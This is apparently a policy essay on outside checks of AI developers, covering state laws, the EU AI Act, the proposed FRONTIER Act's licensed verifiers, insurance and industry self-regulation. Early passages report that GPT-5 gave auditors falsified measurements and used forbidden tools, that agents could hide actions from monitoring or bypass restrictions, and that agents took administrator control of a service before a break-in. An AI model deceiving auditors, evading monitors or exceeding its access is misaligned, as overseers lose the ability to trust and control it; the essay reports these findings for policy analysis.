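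This justifies redacting technical details, but rarely justifies hiding that a redaction exists. It also doesn't justify requiring an assessor to get permission to talk to an engineer who already knows the secrets. Transluce's agreement offers a partial solution, since the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can see evidence that the public can't. The committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so a government body that could read the same version would be a stronger safeguard.

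Invited assessors have also published findings that the developers probably did not welcome. In 2025 Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release and reported, in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, that the model sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It did so less often than o3, which OpenAI could reasonably see as an improvement.

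In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research published harsher findings from a three-week exercise at OpenAI. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass their restrictions. OpenAI let them publish this three months after the Hugging Face break-in, when more bad news about its monitors must have been unwelcome.

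These cases show that invited assessors can criticize the developers that admit them. It is harder to tell what assessors leave out, because the public sees only the findings that their agreements allow them to publish. After the three-week exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else received a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expect more openness in future. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the patches and would need another invitation to do so.

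## Laws and proposals for independent checks on AI developers

A law could let outside evaluators return to a developer without an invitation. The laws passed so far mostly require developers to publish and report more, but leave the testing to the developers themselves.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few companies have done. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, as Boeing's staff were not protected until after the crashes.

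New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have a yearly independent audit, which no other state requires.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified on that ground. OpenAI might still have had to report it, because the law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first.

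In all three states, developers write their own frameworks. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, writes that these laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Hadfield wants an outsider to test the product itself, as in a car crash test, whereas an ordinary audit checks only whether a lab kept its commitments. A lab that promised little could pass such an audit as easily as a SOC 2 audit. A bill before the New York State Senate would add outside verifiers there, but they too would check developers against their own frameworks.

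### Where Europe accepts self-assessment

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for models. It lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, marking exams and judging whether a person can repay a loan. For most of them, the company that builds the system assesses it itself. An outside body must help assess some biometric systems, mainly when the company has not fully applied approved technical standards. It must also help assess products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. A bank's agent for scoring loan applicants would therefore need only a self-assessment. The invoice agent would probably not be on the list. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

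Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties. They must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is clearly no riskier than one already assessed, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that doesn't want an evaluator has little reason to search hard.

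Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

| Job | California and New York | Illinois | EU, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the guardrail | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Setting its rules | Developer | Developer | Developer, within the Act and the code |
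| Testing it | Developer | Developer, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission may also test |
| Reporting its failures | Developer, by a legal deadline | Developer, by law | Developer, by a legal deadline |
| Stopping the system | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |

The state laws mainly change reporting, and the developer still decides whether a reportable event has occurred. Only the EU can stop a model without the developer's consent, and it has barely begun to use its powers.

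### Licensed verifiers

Hadfield's alternative is a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet it. Developers must hire an IVO, and the IVOs compete for their business. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a voluntary version that gives participating developers some protection from lawsuits. The nonprofit Fathom has turned that idea into model legislation.

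According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, California's bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs), SB 813, failed this session. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot that may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

The leading federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organization (IVO). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, estimates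 that roughly five companies would fall in that top group.

The verification would work like this:

1. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
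4. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The department can review the redactions.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model.

This would be a large improvement on the current embedded assessments. OpenAI would no longer be the only one to receive the full report, and an IVO would also examine how the company runs its safety work, so it could ask why staff let the hacking test continue in June. The bill counts any loss of control as an incident, with or without injuries, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting it. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July would have met that deadline if it ran from 20 July, when the company found the evidence. If it ran from 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service,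 OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 8 July, three days before the break-in.

The bill's main weakness is that developers would choose and pay their IVOs. With five clients and, say, four IVOs, most IVOs would depend on a single developer. The bill forbids tying an auditor's fee for the yearly audit to its result, but a firm worried that its client will replace it next year would still feel pressure to report a favorable result.

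Supporters answer that the government can revoke an IVO's licence. It must do so if models the IVO verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That is a real penalty, but a developer can dismiss a strict IVO within months, while a lax one may keep its licence until something goes wrong, perhaps years later. The exception may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the important warnings harder to notice. The bill would further weaken IVOs' incentive to be careful by making them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct.

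The bill offers a partial remedy by letting the department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Random assessments by a different IVO would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, but the bill does not require them.

The standard is also loose. An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion would pass with a 4% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $40 billion. The developer has a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits, and the people exposed to the disaster may not share in those benefits.

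The government could also do the testing itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer that would let the National Security Agency examine powerful models for 30 days or more before release. He argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. Hadfield objects that adequate tests do not exist yet, and that a market for verification would attract the money and talent to develop them. Both can be right, because the agency knows more about cyberweapons than any nonprofit but is a poor choice for judging a company's everyday safety practices.

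The power to stop a model also needs limits. Hadfield writes that in June the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch, and that Anthropic complained that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give written reasons. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could appeal in court.

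### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further action as of September. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

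Trahan is already rewriting the bill. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The changes Trahan summarized on 19 November would instead let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That would make the bill much less appealing to companies that want one national rulebook. Politico reported that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). She has not yet released the full revised text.

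Democrats will control both chambers from January, which helps Trahan, but they need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. At a panel on 1 December, neither Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, nor Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Utah is considering its own audit mandate, and Fiefia said its legislators were working out what to do about companies that choose and pay their auditors.

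### Compulsory insurance

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes replacing hired verifiers with insurers. If developers had to buy liability insurance, an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, whereas a verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

In the earlier example, a guardrail cost 3 and cut expected harm from 10 to 4. Suppose the law makes the supplier liable for 30% of the harm. A fair insurance premium is then 3 without the guardrail and 1.2 with it. The guardrail would save the supplier 1.8 in premiums but cost 3, so the supplier still leaves it out. Insurance alone doesn't increase the supplier's share of the harm, so it needs to be backed by a strict liability rule, and American law is far from having one. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a developer is usually liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that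 a victim can prove would have prevented the harm. Few precautions for AI agents are well established.

Insurance helps more when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. A developer with $20 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $0.2 billion a year, because it can't lose more than it has. A policy that covered the full damage would cost at least $1 billion a year, so the developer would pay for the whole risk and gain from every reduction in it. An insurer also earns nothing from selling AI agents, so it has less of a conflict of interest when judging their safety.

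LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), the institute's comments on a state report, argues more broadly for liability, which increases automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who often know the cheapest ones. Contracts could divide liability among developers, intermediaries and users, but they can't bind a vendor whose payment an agent withholds, because the vendor never signed them.

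However, insurers can price only the risks they can assess. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that they don't know which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never learned to verify their customers' security properly. Insurers' limited capacity is another problem. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that all the private insurers of American nuclear plants together provide policies of only $500 million, with a government scheme above that. This is half the minimum property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act.

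AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as a further source of compensation. Investors would put up money in advance, collect regular payments from the developer, and lose the money if a defined disaster happened. Regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence. However, investors would need information that is currently missing to price them.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that independent verification would give insurers that information. (Freedman runs Fathom, so both have an interest in the IVO model.) This seems right, and it means the two remedies conflict less than the AI Frontiers essay implies. An insurer could even hire the verifier, since the insurer would lose money if the verifier were too lenient. An employee of an AI insurance company, writing on the LawAI blog,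 raises the possibility that insurers will instead let verification become a formality and concentrate on protecting their customers in court. Competing insurers will be tempted to do that if claims are rare, as they would be for catastrophes.

### A regulator that the industry runs

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, proposes letting AI developers write the rules, as American stockbrokers have long done. Every brokerage must belong to FINRA, a private body that the industry funds. FINRA writes rules, inspects and fines its members, and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its major rules and can overturn its decisions.

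Under one proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require the largest AI developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, which most of them already belong to. The forum would gain the power to require tests before release and suspend models released without them. Minor rule changes could take effect immediately, but the agency would have a set period to reverse them. Major changes would take months, which is still faster than passing a law.

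The strongest argument for a rule that binds every developer is competition. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because its rivals were moving quickly, and such a rule would remove that reason. Developers can't easily agree on one themselves because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Congress could exempt a supervised body from those restrictions, as it has for brokers.

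The obvious objection is that the industry would go easy on itself, as has happened in finance. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers, whose self-regulator was FINRA's predecessor, were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade high. The scandal led the SEC to require more outsiders on that regulator's board. Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public.

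That answer works better for 3,000 brokers than for a dozen AI developers. A small broker harmed by a rule may complain, but a dozen developers could easily agree on rules that suit them all. Thomas would give each company a seat on the board. With 12 companies, an independent majority would need at least 13 more directors who understand advanced AI and have no ties to the industry, and finding them may be harder than writing the rules.

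The supervised body is still a serious option for setting rules, because developers know which rules would work and would all be bound by them. It is poorly suited to testing whether members obey. FINRA does inspect brokers, but here a handful of developers would pay the inspectors and control their budget. The agency could choose a verifier to do the testing instead.

### Separating the seller from the checker

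The most direct remedy is to ban companies from combining the roles that create the conflict of interest. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to the companies they audit. Auditors therefore no longer risk losing a large consulting contract by being strict. The act also required audit firms to change the partner in charge of each audit every five years.

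The FRONTIER Act borrows some of this. It would bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. Promptfoo could not audit OpenAI, its owner, and an auditing business owned by Microsoft could not audit OpenAI or Anthropic, because Microsoft has invested in both. But the clause would apparently let Promptfoo audit Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which would give it an incentive to be too harsh. The department would later write separate rules for IVOs, which would have to ensure that IVOs are independent of the whole industry.

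Such a ban need only stop a supplier from certifying that its own guardrail works, or from owning the firm that certifies it. Suppliers should still be allowed to provide guardrails. A law that stopped Nvidia from supplying OpenShell, or Amazon from blocking public access to its storage buckets, would remove useful protection and leave small customers to buy their own.

There is limited evidence that separating consulting from auditing improves audits. In a 2005 review of the research, the legal scholar Roberta Romano reported that most studies found no link between consulting fees and worse audits, and criticised Congress for banning the services anyway. The studies mostly used indirect signs of a bad audit, so they could have missed an effect. The findings also give reason to doubt that consulting contracts were ever the main problem, since the company being audited also pays the audit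 fee.

A central pool would address the problem with that fee. The government would collect it from developers and assign each developer a verifier from the licensed list, as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors to factories. The FRONTIER Act already has the department license the verifiers and collect registration fees from developers, so the change would be modest. The objection is that there are too few verifiers to assign. If four exist and two have recently worked for a developer, only two remain to choose between at random. The pool could begin with re-checks, which need fewer people than full assessments.

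### When a duty on one company lets another do less

Each of these remedies has to apply to some company in the supply chain, and putting a duty on the wrong one can reduce safety. The computer scientists Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modelled this as a game in 2025. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a general developer builds a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The developer and the specialist share the revenue as they agreed beforehand. In this game, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe than having no standard.

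In a simplified example with invented numbers, the developer and the specialist split revenue equally. Customers pay 40 for the product, plus 4 for each unit of safety, up to six units, so each company gets 2 more per unit. A unit costs the developer 1.5 and the specialist 2.5, so the developer builds all six units and the specialist adds none. Suppose a law then requires the specialist's product to have at least five units.

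| | No law | Specialist must reach 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer builds | 6 | 0 |
| Safety the specialist adds | 0 | 5 |
| Safety of the finished product | 6 | 5 |
| Developer's profit | 23 | 30 |
| Specialist's profit | 32 | 17.5 |

Before the law, if the developer left out safety work, the product would have lacked it, and both the developer and the specialist would have lost revenue. After the law, the developer can leave that work to the specialist, who must do it to stay in business but has no reason to go beyond the minimum, so the product becomes less safe even though everyone obeys the law.

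A stricter rule avoids this. If the specialist had to reach seven units, it would supply all seven, at a cost of 17.5. Requiring the developer to build six and the finished product to reach seven would cost less, at 11.5 in total.

The second result is more encouraging, because a good standard that applies to both companies can leave both better off. Suppose a unit of safety costs 3 for the company that adds it and brings each company 2. Neither will add one voluntarily, because it would spend 3 to gain 2. If the law makes each add one, which neither could trust the other to do on its own, each spends 3 and gains 4.

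This effect is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured it in AI. The theory assumes that a regulator can measure safety on one scale, and that one company's safeguards can replace another's. The second assumption is only partly true of agents. A payment limit at the bank can replace the model's caution about large payments, but not its ability to recognise a fraudulent invoice.

Still, the EU's rules for high-risk uses resemble the problem case in the model. They put most duties on the company that builds the finished system, while developers of ordinary general-purpose models have to provide little more than documentation. If those rules are weak, model developers could reasonably leave more of the safety work to their customers. Guardrails could have the same effect, because a developer that knows every bank runs its agents in OpenShell has less reason to train them to refuse bad requests.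 Regulators could check for this by testing a developer's models without added guardrails before and after a rule takes effect.

### Chipmakers and guardrail makers

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply to companies that train models. Nvidia trains some, so the bill could cover it if one of them were large enough, but only for its models. Nobody would have to test OpenShell or Sentry, or report when they fail. An IVO could examine how OpenAI uses OpenShell as part of OpenAI's own protections, but that would reveal little about how the software works at a bank.

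A cloud company might be affected only if the Secretary ordered a model suspended. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer defy it, presumably including the company whose computers run the model.

The bills aimed at chipmakers, including the Chip Security Act, concern exports. Among the bills that Crowell & Moring surveyed, the Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to addressing agent guardrails. It would have the government's standards institute write standards for using agents securely, with several layers of protection. The AI Agent Accountability Act would let victims of hacking by agents sue the agents' operators and developers. Neither bill would require independent testing of guardrails.

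European law goes further, though mostly by accident. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's builder the information and access it needs. Free open-source tools are exempt, so this would cover Sentry but probably not OpenShell. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, sets security requirements for nearly all software and connected hardware. It requires outside assessment of some products, including firewalls and software that isolates programs from one another, which might well include agent sandboxes. But the makers of open-source products can assess themselves if they publish the technical documents. The assessment also concerns the product's security, not how well it recognises a misbehaving agent.

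This gap is significant because operators rely on a guardrail exactly when the model has failed. The easiest way to narrow it would be to require guardrail makers to report failures, as developers already must. A supplier of a widely used agent guardrail would have to tell the government and its customers within days of learning that the guardrail had let a prohibited action through. This would need no new verifiers or agreed safety standard, and other suppliers could learn from the reported failures.

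### The case against mandates

Huang's complaint that regulation distracts from engineering is not the strongest objection. The industry's best-known cost figure comes from the trade group CCIA, which estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster use of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of almost no use for judging audits.

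As a rough illustration, a verifier with 100 specialists, at an assumed $1 million each, would cost $100 million a year. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top group spends over $3 billion a year on AI, so the verifier would cost about 3% of its AI budget. Five of the world's richest companies could afford that. The yearly audit for the middle group would have to be much smaller, because those companies may spend only about $330 million a year.

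The shortage of qualified people is a better objection. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry, and that most researchers able to evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies building them. If checks become mandatory before there are enough independent experts, they will be like factory audits without any measurements. The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage by starting the duty only a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence, and by requiring a yearly public report on the verifier market. The duty could also create the supply of verifiers, since few people will train for a profession that has no guaranteed customers.

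Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, asked at the December panel what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. Congress has not settled either question, and two auditors would apply a standard like "benefits outweigh the risk" differently. But some checks need not wait, because an auditor can already determine whether a developer followed its own framework, investigated an alert or reported an incident on time.

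Mandates can also protect the companies they regulate from competition, because a start-up can't spread the cost of complying over as many customers. Thomas doubts that this matters for the most advanced models, which already cost billions to train. The bill's spending thresholds also exempt smaller companies. But IVOs could learn their work from five developers and come to treat those companies' methods as the only acceptable ones. A newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar design could then have trouble passing.

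Rules also become outdated quickly. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for leaving technical standards to the verifiers instead of fixing them in law. But the bill also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the department may raise but not lower. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years and fall outside the law, although it would be just as dangerous. Letting the department move the threshold in either direction, with public notice, would fix this.
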